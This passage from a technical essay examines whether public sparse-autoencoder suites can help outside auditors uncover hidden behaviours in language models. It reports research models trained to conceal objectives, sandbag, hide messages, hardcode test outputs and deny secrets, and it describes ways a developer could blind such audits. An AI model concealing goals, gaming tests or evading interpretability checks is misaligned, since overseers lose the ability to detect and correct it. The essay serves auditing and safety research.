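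The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 runs in total. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it had only a chat window.

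In the SAE runs, the agent could also call up a list of features, which Sheshadri and colleagues prepared as follows:

1. They put 50 general questions to the target model and recorded its activations at layer 50.
2. They ran the activations through Goodfire's SAE and kept the 50 strongest features at each token, with Goodfire's labels.
3. A language model threw out the features whose labels concerned only grammar or other low-level matters.
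4. The same language model scored whether the remaining features at each token shared a theme, and Sheshadri and colleagues dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

The agent got the same list whatever it suspected. It couldn't run the SAE on prompts it chose, even though several of the behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. One model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. An auditor with the SAE files could do more, so AuditBench tests a fairly weak use of SAEs.

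The SAEs helped little on any of the four kinds of model. On the models that were harder to audit, the agent did worse with tools that use a model's internals than with chat alone, by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points across the five such tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested.

The SAE runs had one clear success, with a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation and had the milder training against confession. The agent identified this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. The listed features included some about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent asked the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

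There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Sheshadri and colleagues set the 0.4 threshold by testing it on 12 of their models, including this one, and they chose this one as a highlight from 56 models. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, luck alone would produce a gain at least this large in about 1 comparison in 130, so one such case among 56 would not be very surprising. However, the features did point to the right subject and the agent's questions followed from them, which makes luck a less likely explanation. It is also possible that the SAE had picked up the subject of the training documents, many of which would have been about AI regulation, rather than the bias itself. The subject may be harder to detect in a model that acquires a bias in some other way.

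The opposite happened with a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers expected by the tests. The SAE list for that model contained a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the secret, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that surfacing relevant evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it, and they expect the problem to shrink as agents become more capable. The relevant feature is easy to spot in a long list when you already know the answer, so a better reader might have missed it too.

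### A hidden objective, and one feature in three models

AuditBench grew out of a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised with human players and published in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. Four teams investigated a model that exploited systematic errors in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The model concealed this, but three of the four teams discovered its objective. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic researchers later had AI agents play the same game.

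The original game provides little evidence about downloaded suites, because Anthropic hadn't released the model. The teams relied on the organisers for the model, any SAEs, and assurance that the SAEs were complete and matched the model. That was reasonable because the organisers wanted a fair test, but an auditor who relies on a company in the same way while investigating it can't assume the same goodwill.

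The replication is more useful for this purpose. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was trained to have the same objective, and both the model and its training data were published. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that simple methods using only the model's inputs and outputs failed to uncover the objective, and that a brief SAE analysis picked out a feature from the original Llama model instead.

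*43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a follow-up by another researcher, compared answers that kept the replicated model's objective hidden with answers that admitted it, using 3,573 pairs from one of the published datasets. After a strict correction for testing so many features at once, 43 features were consistently more active in the concealing answers. However, the method needs examples of confession, and an auditor who has those already knows the hidden objective.

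The same author's *When Are Concealment Features Learned* traces four of the 43 features through the stages of the model's training. Three of the four feature numbers are also among the roughly 40 that the sandbagging researchers listed, out of 65,536 in Goodfire's SAE. That overlap would be extremely unlikely if the numbers came from different SAEs, so both studies almost certainly used Goodfire's. Sharing an SAE makes it possible to compare models that different people trained for different purposes.

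Feature 33,404, the most interesting of the three, is labeled "Indonesian and Malay language grammatical particles" by Goodfire. It was among the ten strongest features for 81 of 100 Alpaca prompts in Cedar and 35 in Oak, but was absent from the original Llama's list. In the replicated model, the follow-up describes it as strongly induced by training and absent from the original. So two sandbaggers and a model that exploits reward models share a feature that the original doesn't show, and its label has no obvious connection to any of them. If the red team had given Cedar and Oak a habit of switching languages, that could explain the feature in those two, but not in the third. The feature may respond to a general effect of further training on this Llama model. An auditor who saw it in only one of the models could easily mistake it for a clue to that model's hidden behavior.

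The other two shared features, 57,634 and 53,054, show the risk of false alarms. Both are more active when the replicated model conceals its objective than when it confesses, but they are also the two strongest features in the untouched Llama model when it takes ability tests. Goodfire's label for 53,054 is about keeping "a careful, diplomatic tone", while the follow-up describes it as appreciative or validating deflection. Both descriptions may fit the passages they were based on, but the second sounds much more incriminating.

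### Secrets planted in Gemma models

The best result for downloaded SAEs so far comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge and to deny having it:

- A word-game model, made from Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever saying it. The word doesn't appear in its training text, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
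- A gender model, also made from Gemma 2 9B, answers questions in a way that suits a woman, or in another version a man. It denies knowing the user's gender.
- A hidden-instruction model, made from Llama 3.3 70B, obeys an instruction that the prompt contains in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. It refuses to reveal what the instruction is.

For the Gemma models, Cywiński and colleagues used Google's first Gemma Scope suite, with labels from Neuronpedia. They chose layer 32 for the word game and layer 23 for gender by trial. They don't specify whether Google trained those SAEs on the base or the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base version is more likely, since most of the suite covers base models, but the secret-keeping models were built from the chat version. For the Llama model, they used Goodfire's SAE at layer 50 because no other layer had a public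 SAE.

To decide which features to show the auditor, they scored each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average strength at chosen tokens of the prompt and $d_f$ is its density, the share of tokens in a large sample of text at which it is active. The logarithm pushes down features that are active almost everywhere. For example, a feature active at half of all tokens gets a weight of about 0.7, and one active at one token in 10,000 gets 9.2. The common feature ranks higher only if it is more than 13 times as strong. Densities are therefore another thing for an auditor to take on trust. Cywiński and colleagues took Gemma Scope's from Neuronpedia but measured those of Goodfire's SAE themselves, on 2 million tokens of web text.

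The auditor was a small language model, either Gemma 3 4B or Llama 3.1 8B. It received a conversation with the secret-keeper, along with the top features' labels in one version and the tokens whose vectors lie closest to each top feature's direction in another. Finding these tokens requires the SAE's weights but no labels. Some conversations were ordinary, and in others the user pressed the secret-keeper to reveal its secret.

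| Secret and type of conversation | Conversation only | With feature labels | With closest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, ordinary | 42.1 | 62.4 | 84.7 |
| Word, pressed | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Gender, ordinary | 51.8 | 85.4 | 57.6 |
| Gender, pressed | 50.5 | 87.0 | 60.7 |
| Hidden instruction, ordinary | 23.7 | 19.9 | 35.0 |
| Hidden instruction, pressed | 13.4 | 26.3 | 42.5 |

The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and guessing the gender at random would give 50. The figures for the hidden instruction are GPT-4's scores out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came to the truth.

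The control experiment makes these results more convincing. Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same information, but taken from the models before the secret training. On the word game, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 19.0% with labels and to 8.9% with tokens, because irrelevant features misled the auditor. On gender, accuracy with labels was exactly 50%. So the gains came from something the secret training had added to the models, and SAEs trained earlier could still detect it. This is encouraging for an auditor who has to use a suite made for an earlier version of the target.

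In the word game, every version of the auditor was nearly always wrong when the user pressed the model for the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse such a request without using its secret, so the word may not be in the activations for an SAE to find. An auditor therefore needs prompts that make the model use its secret, as well as prompts that ask about it.

Labels helped far more than tokens in finding the gender, but tokens did better for the word and the hidden instruction. Tokens probably did better for the word because labels tend to be broad. A label about precious metals, for example, wouldn't show whether the word is "gold" or "silver". Cywiński and colleagues note that the usefulness of labels depends heavily on their quality. On the hidden instruction in ordinary conversations, the auditor did slightly worse with Goodfire's labels than with no SAE, while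 the same SAE's closest tokens helped. An auditor who isn't sure a suite's labels are good could use the token method as a partial substitute, at least for secrets of a word or two.

Cywiński and colleagues used knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. For each secret, they also chose suitable tokens at which to read the activations, such as the pronouns "I" and "my" in the gender prompts. The training data can also make an audit too easy. In an earlier draft of the study, they hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for the two Gemma models, and tools that read the models' internals were unrealistically effective on the word game. The final version uses ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-bearing data. The models still learned their secrets in one short round of training, and secrets that emerge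 over longer training may be spread more widely through the model and harder to read.

### Released models

A full outside audit would take a model as its developer released it and use the developer's own suite to look for behaviour that the developer had not disclosed. None of the experiments above did this. In each, either the researchers or someone else had planted the behaviour. Alibaba's demonstration with a Qwen model that slipped into Chinese did concern an unplanted fault, but it was not an outside audit because Alibaba developed Qwen.

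The Gemma experiments come closest to an independent audit. Google made both the suite and the underlying model, and the two lead authors work in Warsaw and Oxford. But they used Gemma 2 without a planted secret only as a control, not as a model to audit. Three of the seven authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, had also helped make Gemma Scope, so the study wasn't entirely independent of the suite's maker.

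AuditBench contains one example of an undisclosed fault that nobody had planted. After finishing their answer, some of the models went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled and traced it to an error in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. They discovered the fault by having a language model read the agents' transcripts, not by using an SAE.

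The evidence on downloaded suites is also narrow. For Llama, it all comes from one layer of one model, and for suites made by the model's developer, it comes from two layers of Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024. In both AuditBench and the secret-keeping experiments, methods that only prompt the model did better than SAEs. The best of them found the behaviour in 58% of AuditBench runs and scored above 95 out of 100 on two of the three secrets. Most of the harmful features that Goodfire removed before publishing concerned graphic criminal content, but none of the planted behaviours did, so we can't tell from these results how much the removal hinders an auditor.

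## What can a suite miss or mislabel when everyone is honest?

An honestly made SAE still has gaps. Goodfire had no reason to sabotage its SAE, but the SAE gave the automated auditor little help with most of the planted behaviours. A feature may be missing because of the training text, the random seed, or the size of the dictionary. An SAE trained on one version of a model may also fit another version badly. Even when the right feature exists, its label may mislead the auditor.

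### Concepts that are rare in the training text

Training an SAE reduces its average error over all the tokens in the training text. A feature for a concept lowers the error only at tokens where the concept is present, so its contribution is roughly the improvement at each such token multiplied by how often such tokens occur. Because the dictionary has a limited number of features, it may leave out rare concepts in favor of common ones.

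Suppose a concept appears once in every 10 million tokens, so a billion training tokens contain about 100 instances of it. Training a TopK SAE with 32,768 features and 50 active per token on those billion tokens produces 50 billion feature activations, or about 1.5 million for the average feature. A feature devoted to the rare concept would activate about 1/15,000 as often, so training would probably use that feature for something that reduces reconstruction error more.

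If the concept is a trigger phrase that somebody invented for a hidden behaviour, ordinary web text contains no instance of it. The SAE may have features for the individual words of the phrase, but it was never trained on the activations that the model produces when the trigger works. It would still build some reconstruction of those activations from other features, so the auditor would get a plausible list of features, none of them about the trigger.

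Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts, so nobody can count how many an SAE has missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect solution was possible. In the more realistic of two versions, the most common directions appeared in about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000.

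All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in that version. JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens at once) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes) recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, while plain TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. Even the rarest direction in this test was about 30 times as common as the once-in-10-million concept.

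Sparse autoencoders can miss directions even when none of them is rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made all their artificial directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. The artificial directions also occurred independently, whereas real concepts tend to appear together. Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make the real task harder, but the exact percentages probably don't carry over to any released suite.

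Standard quality checks can leave out rare features that an SAE has learned. When Korznikov et al. scored SAEs for real models, they excluded as dead any feature active on fewer than one token in a million. A perfect feature for a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would be excluded. He et al. counted a Llama Scope feature as inactive if it never activated over 100,000 tokens. They considered about 10% inactive features acceptable and noted that these include both very rare features and training failures.

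Training an SAE on more text of the same kind gives it more examples of each concept, but may not determine which features it learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens and warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

The length of the training documents matters too. He et al. cut their training documents to 1,024 tokens, then tested two of the SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens of these longer documents, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. That decline is modest, but the test stopped at 8,192 tokens, and an AI agent's record of a long task can be far longer.

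### Random starting weights

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, changing only the seed. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and compared the pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared between larger SAEs, with about 131,000 features each, on Llama 3 8B.

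This happens because many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well. Training improves a dictionary in small steps from its starting point until it reaches one of these, and it doesn't evaluate the others.

Adding more SAEs recovers missed features only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on a Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Rarely active features were the least likely to be shared, and an auditor looking for a rare behaviour may need those features.

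Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well which passages would activate it. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to stray characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. An auditor who downloaded the second SAE could have searched for the citation feature without finding it.

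Some studies have found smaller differences. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which SAEs for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. They note that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. In their own tests, that design also gave more overlap than TopK, and overlap fell as they added features or let more of them be active. The SAEs in Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope were trained with TopK and have at least 32,000 features, so the lower overlap figures probably apply better to those suites.

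The strongest reply is that the unstable features hardly matter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. Stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' contribution to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also tended to occupy the same region of activation space across SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs were dividing up the same information in different ways.

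This is reassuring about ordinary text, where the average effect of a feature is the right thing to measure, but less reassuring for an audit. A feature for a hidden behaviour that appears once in a million conversations would also have a tiny average effect and could easily count as unstable.

Seeds also affect how strongly one SAE can confirm a finding from another. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the first Gemma Scope from the same seed. If an auditor finds similar features at neighbouring layers of that suite, part of the resemblance may come from the shared seed, so the second feature is weaker confirmation than it appears.

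### The size of the dictionary

The maker also decides how many features an SAE has, which changes what an auditor can look up. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took features from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one for the same layer. Some reduced the smaller SAE's error, so it must have been missing that information. Others increased the error, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and the reconstruction now included it twice. They tested eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope.

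Larger SAEs add new features, but they also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent these with six features, and a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the nine combinations because it rewards having few active features, but then no feature stands for blue.

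Leask and colleagues looked for real combinations of this kind by training a second, smaller SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into several others, including features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

The width of an SAE can change the result of an audit. If a model flatters its users, a narrow SAE might have a single feature for praise that is active in every flattering answer and ranks near the top of the auditor's list. A wide SAE might instead have separate features for praising code, essays and business plans. Each would be active in only some of the answers, and all of them might rank too low for the auditor to notice.

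A narrow SAE can hide a problem in the opposite way, by covering a specific concept only with a general feature. In the wide Llama Scope SAE at layer 15, He and colleagues found a feature for Brexit alone, but the nearest feature in the narrow one covered historical movements in general. An auditor with the narrow SAE could learn that a suspicious answer involved politics and history, but not that it was about Brexit.

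Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which one feature represents words starting with L and another represents the word "lion". The "lion" feature can also encode that the word starts with L, so activating both would use an extra feature for no gain. The general feature then doesn't activate on "lion", although its label mentions no exception. Similarly, a feature for deceiving the user could stay at zero during one kind of deception because a narrower feature represents it instead. An auditor who saw the well-labelled deception feature at zero might conclude that there was no deception.

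Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes to see which suits the task. Both Gemma Scope suites and Llama Scope allow this, but Goodfire published only one size for each Llama model.

### A different version of the model

Further training changes a model's activations. The model can start using directions that an SAE trained on the earlier version has no features for. An existing direction can also take on a new role, so that its old feature still activates but the label is out of date.

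He et al. tested how well Llama Scope, which they trained on the base model, works on the chat model. They ran about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and replaced the residual stream at each layer with an SAE's reconstruction. At every layer except the last, they found no significant increase in the loss or the number of active features. At layer 15, the wide SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model.

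He and colleagues warn that the smaller increase doesn't show that the SAE suits the chat model better, because next-word prediction in those conversations may be less sensitive to errors. A loss score also can't show whether the SAE has features for what chat training added, since the additions may affect only a few tokens. The result doesn't hold for every model, as the SAEs for a small Gemma 4 base model failed on its chat version.

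A harder test is to have the model perform a task with the SAE in place. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) mainly study deliberate tampering, but they first measured three suites as released. They had each model solve 139 tasks from HumanEval, a standard programming test, while an SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer, and repeated this for nearly every layer. They also measured loss recovered on web text at three layers of each model.

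| Suite and target model | SAEs trained on | Loss recovered (layers) | Programming tasks passed with an SAE inserted, median over layers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 4B chat | Chat model | 98.8%, 99.3%, 94.7% (7, 13, 31) | 66.2% (33.8 to 74.8%) |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 1.7B | Base model | 21.5%, 63.8%, 76.8% (5, 13, 19) | 63.7% (48.9 to 71.9%) |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base model | 98.6%, 96.8%, 96.1% (4, 13, 20) | 20.1% (0 to 68.3%) |

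Without an SAE, the Llama model passed 67.6% of the tasks. With Llama Scope inserted, the median pass rate fell to 20.1%, and at the worst layer the model solved none of them. Yet loss recovered was above 96% at all three layers that Ahlers and colleagues checked. The Qwen suite had poor loss recovered but a respectable pass rate.

Programs can fail even when loss recovered is high, partly because a single wrong token can break a program. If an SAE's errors gave each token a 0.5% chance of breaking the program, a 200-token program would survive only about 37% of the time. Errors that rare would barely change the average loss over web text.

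The cause of the Llama result is unclear. Using base-model SAEs on a chat model could explain it, but Ahlers and colleagues did the same with Qwen, which kept most of its coding ability. They found about 33 active features per token in the Llama SAEs, whereas He and colleagues designed them to average 50. That gap could come from the different text, the chat model, or a difference in how the two groups loaded and scaled the files. Ahlers and colleagues regard the quality of the released SAEs as a limitation of their study. They used one SAE configuration per model, so the table can't show which of the three suites is best overall.

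A simpler explanation for the low Qwen scores may be that the Qwen team's SAEs never trained on the extreme activations that are common at the first token of a text. Ahlers and colleagues measured loss recovered on passages of 128 tokens. The SAE may reconstruct the first token of each passage very badly, and every later token can attend to it. In the programming test, they replaced activations only from the last token of the prompt onwards, which left the first token intact. This would explain why the suite did badly on loss recovered and well on programming, but nobody has tested it.

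An auditor who only reads features doesn't put the reconstruction into the model, so the model's answers don't get worse. The pass rates still matter because whatever the Llama model needed to write working programs was missing from the reconstruction, and therefore from the list of active features. An auditor who used Llama Scope to look for deliberately insecure code would lack some of the information the model uses to write code.

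### Labels that are wrong or too broad

Many automatic labels are mediocre. Paulo and Belrose tested how well the labels of their 32,768-feature SAEs separated 100 passages that activated each feature from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. For some features, no good label may exist. He and colleagues checked a sample of Llama Scope features by hand and found no discernible pattern in about 10% of them.

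Labels for complex behaviour are a particular worry, because auditors care more about deception or planning than about percent signs. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seem to stand for reasoning. They worked with several open models and SAEs, including Gemma Scope 2, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran worked solutions and ordinary web text through each model and picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two. Earlier studies had used this kind of comparison to identify "reasoning features".
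2. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and data, between 45 and 90% of the features became significantly more active.
3. They gave up to 20 of the remaining features in each setting to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. It guessed what pattern a feature was detecting, then wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the pattern disappeared.

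Ma and colleagues analysed 248 features in the third step, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. For 236 of them, the procedure attributed the activity with high confidence to something other than reasoning. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook problem. One of the SAEs did no better even though its developer had trained it partly on reasoning text.

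They also have a theoretical explanation. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue, such as the direction for the word "wait", plus a reasoning component that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and is spread over many directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, $a$ is its strength, $g$ is a random combination of $k-1$ other directions with an average squared length of 1, and $b$ is the strength of the reasoning component. Even if the SAE's dictionary contains every one of these directions, an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of each coefficient and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero.

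For example, let $a = b = 1$, let the reasoning component be spread over 100 directions, and let $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The reasoning coefficients are typically about 0.1, so subtracting 0.2 sets about 95% of them to zero. The two components were equally strong in the activation, but the SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and only about 1% of the reasoning component's. An auditor would find a feature that reliably separates reasoning from other text but responds only to the word "wait". Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. They describe the model as simplified because it covers how a finished SAE represents an activation, not how training shapes the dictionary.

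These experiments don't rule out that SAEs contain information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may be spread over many features, or that a feature may respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. Their definition is also strict, because a feature fails if a paraphrase switches it off. They cut all texts into pieces of 64 tokens, which may be too short for some kinds of reasoning to appear. For an audit, the result is a reason to be cautious about feature labels. If a feature labeled "planning to deceive" actually responds to the phrase "they won't notice", it would activate on a crime novel that contains the phrase and miss a model that deceives without using it.

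Korznikov and colleagues raise a more general doubt, about whether good label scores show that an SAE has learned anything about the model. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three handicapped kinds:

- In the first, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and training could adjust only when each feature switched on.
- In the second, the weights that decide when a feature switches on stayed random, apart from a threshold, and training could adjust the directions.
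- In the third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The third kind came close to the ordinary SAEs on every test. In one design, its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. It was about as good as the ordinary SAE at editing a single fact, such as changing the country that the model associates with Paris without changing the language. Even with completely random directions, the best single feature identified concepts such as the sentiment of a review about as accurately as in an ordinary SAE, and both scored 0.70 at one setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck.

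The third kind is less random than the name "random baseline" suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have up to 36% of its squared length in other directions, which leaves considerable room to learn. On other tests, the completely random directions did clearly worse than an ordinary SAE of the same design. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85%, and scored about 0.6 on editing facts, compared with about 0.73. So training does improve the directions, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

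The criticism applies directly to the scores published with the labels, because an SAE that stayed close to its random initialization had nearly the same scores. It adds to Liu and Deng's objection that such labels are only correlational.

### Can better training fix this?

Several groups have reduced these faults by changing how they train sparse autoencoders. Feature absorption depends on words that often appear together, so *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis. With 20 active features per token, the score for resistance to absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 out of 100 on Pythia 160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. The gains shrank with more active features, and the score fell slightly in two of the Gemma settings.

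They also tested the SAEs on text unlike the training data, using simple classifiers built on the SAEs' features. Masking improved these classifiers by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma. Classifiers built directly on the models' activations still did better, so the SAEs were losing useful information.

The effects of chance can also be reduced. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes SAEs with different seeds more alike. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the distinct features of several SAEs into a single SAE that was more stable and explained as much variance as before.

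A suite's maker can't improve everything by training longer on more data with more features, because some improvements conflict. TopK recovered far more of the artificial directions than the other designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried, but it depended more on the random seed than ReLU did in tests by Paulo and Belrose. A wider dictionary finds concepts that a narrow one misses, but it also combines more concepts and shares fewer features across seeds.

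The evidence also comes mostly from small experiments. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used dictionaries of 4,096 features on models with at most about 2 billion parameters. The new methods can help an auditor only after a maker retrains a suite with them, and most suites auditors use today are older than these papers.

### Why finding nothing proves little

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can test it. Inserting words that strongly activate it into harmless text shows whether it responds only to vocabulary, and suppressing it shows whether the model's behaviour depends on it. An auditor who finds no suspicious feature cannot run these tests. The model may not have the behaviour, or the autoencoder's training text may have lacked examples of it, or the random seed, the dictionary size or a bad label may have hidden it.

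Some invented numbers show how unequal the two results are. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour. The suite reveals the behaviour 40% of the time if the model has it, and the search produces a false lead 5% of the time if it doesn't.

- Finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to about 7%.
- Finding a lead raises it to 47%. If the auditor then applies a test that 80% of true leads and 10% of false ones pass, and the lead passes, the probability rises to 88%.

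If the suite were more sensitive and revealed the behaviour 90% of the time when it was present, finding nothing would lower the probability that the model has it to about 1%. The auditor therefore needs to know how often a suite reveals behaviours that are present, and can measure this only by planting behaviours in a model. For Goodfire's SAE, existing experiments suggest a low rate.

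## Can a suite be trusted if the audited company made it?

A suite can have all the faults described so far even if its maker has no stake in the audit. But developers that make suites for their own models, as Google and Alibaba do, have a stake because a bad finding can drive away customers or attract regulators.

A developer could mislead an auditor by leaving things out of the suite, by training the model so that the suite's features stay inactive, or by publishing altered files. Only publishing altered files would be plainly dishonest, because gaps in a suite are often innocent and a developer can have good reasons to train a model on its own features.

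### Leaving things out

A developer can influence an audit by choosing which SAEs to publish, even if the SAEs and their scores are accurate. Suppose it trains an SAE for each of a model's 60 layers and finds that the feature for flattering the user is clearest at layers 35 to 38. It then releases only the SAEs for layers 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, explaining that five files are easier to host than 60. The explanation is true, but the auditor has no SAE for the layers where the feature is clearest.

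An outsider can't tell whether a developer left layers out of a suite to hide something or to save money. Goodfire published autoencoders for only one layer of each Llama model, although it had no reason to protect Meta. Google offers its recommended middle setting at only four depths of each Gemma 3 model, probably because covering every layer would have cost much more.

It also matters which version of a model the company trained the SAEs on. Companies usually add refusals, a polite manner and any favouritism towards their own products when they train a base model to converse. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, so their SAEs may have no features for behaviours added later.

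A company labelling features of its own model could also choose the milder of two defensible labels. For example, feature 53,054 in Goodfire's SAE has one description about a diplomatic tone and another about deflection. Neither came from Meta, the model's developer, but a developer would naturally prefer the diplomatic one.

Alibaba also attaches conditions to its suite. *Qwen-Scope* prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research. Anyone who breaks the rules automatically loses permission to use the suite, and the project's owner has the final say on what they mean. An auditor working for a regulator or a customer might suppress features to see how the model changes, and Alibaba could argue that this breaks the rules. Losing permission may matter little in practice, since nobody can recall a downloaded file, but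 an auditor should settle whether the rules allow the work before starting.

### Training the model on the features that auditors read

The Qwen team wants to use SAEs to improve models as well as study them, and *Qwen-Scope* describes several training methods that use SAEs. The most important one for auditors concerns unexpected code-switching, in which a model answering in one language slips into another. This affected fewer than 1% of answers from the team's Qwen3 models. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, but gives it no direct signal that the slip is wrong.

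The team first looked for features much more active on text in one language than in the others. The raw score of the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before a model slipped into Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the slip made the slip less likely, while subtracting another language's feature made almost no difference.

The team then added a penalty to the training loss, so that the model would learn to keep the feature quiet by itself:

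$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in S}\max\left(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the target answer, and $S$ is the set of features for the unwanted language. The encoder gives feature $s$ a raw score $f_s(x)$ at an activation $x$ from text in another language. The feature's average raw score in that language is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, if the Chinese feature averages 1 on English text but scores 6 on a token in an English answer, the penalty there is 5, and it disappears once the score falls to 1.

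The Qwen team tested the method on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. After ordinary fine-tuning, 0.81% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers contained unwanted Chinese, compared with 0.22% with the penalty. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell less, from 0.96% to 0.66%. The two models' scores on seven standard tests changed by less than three points.

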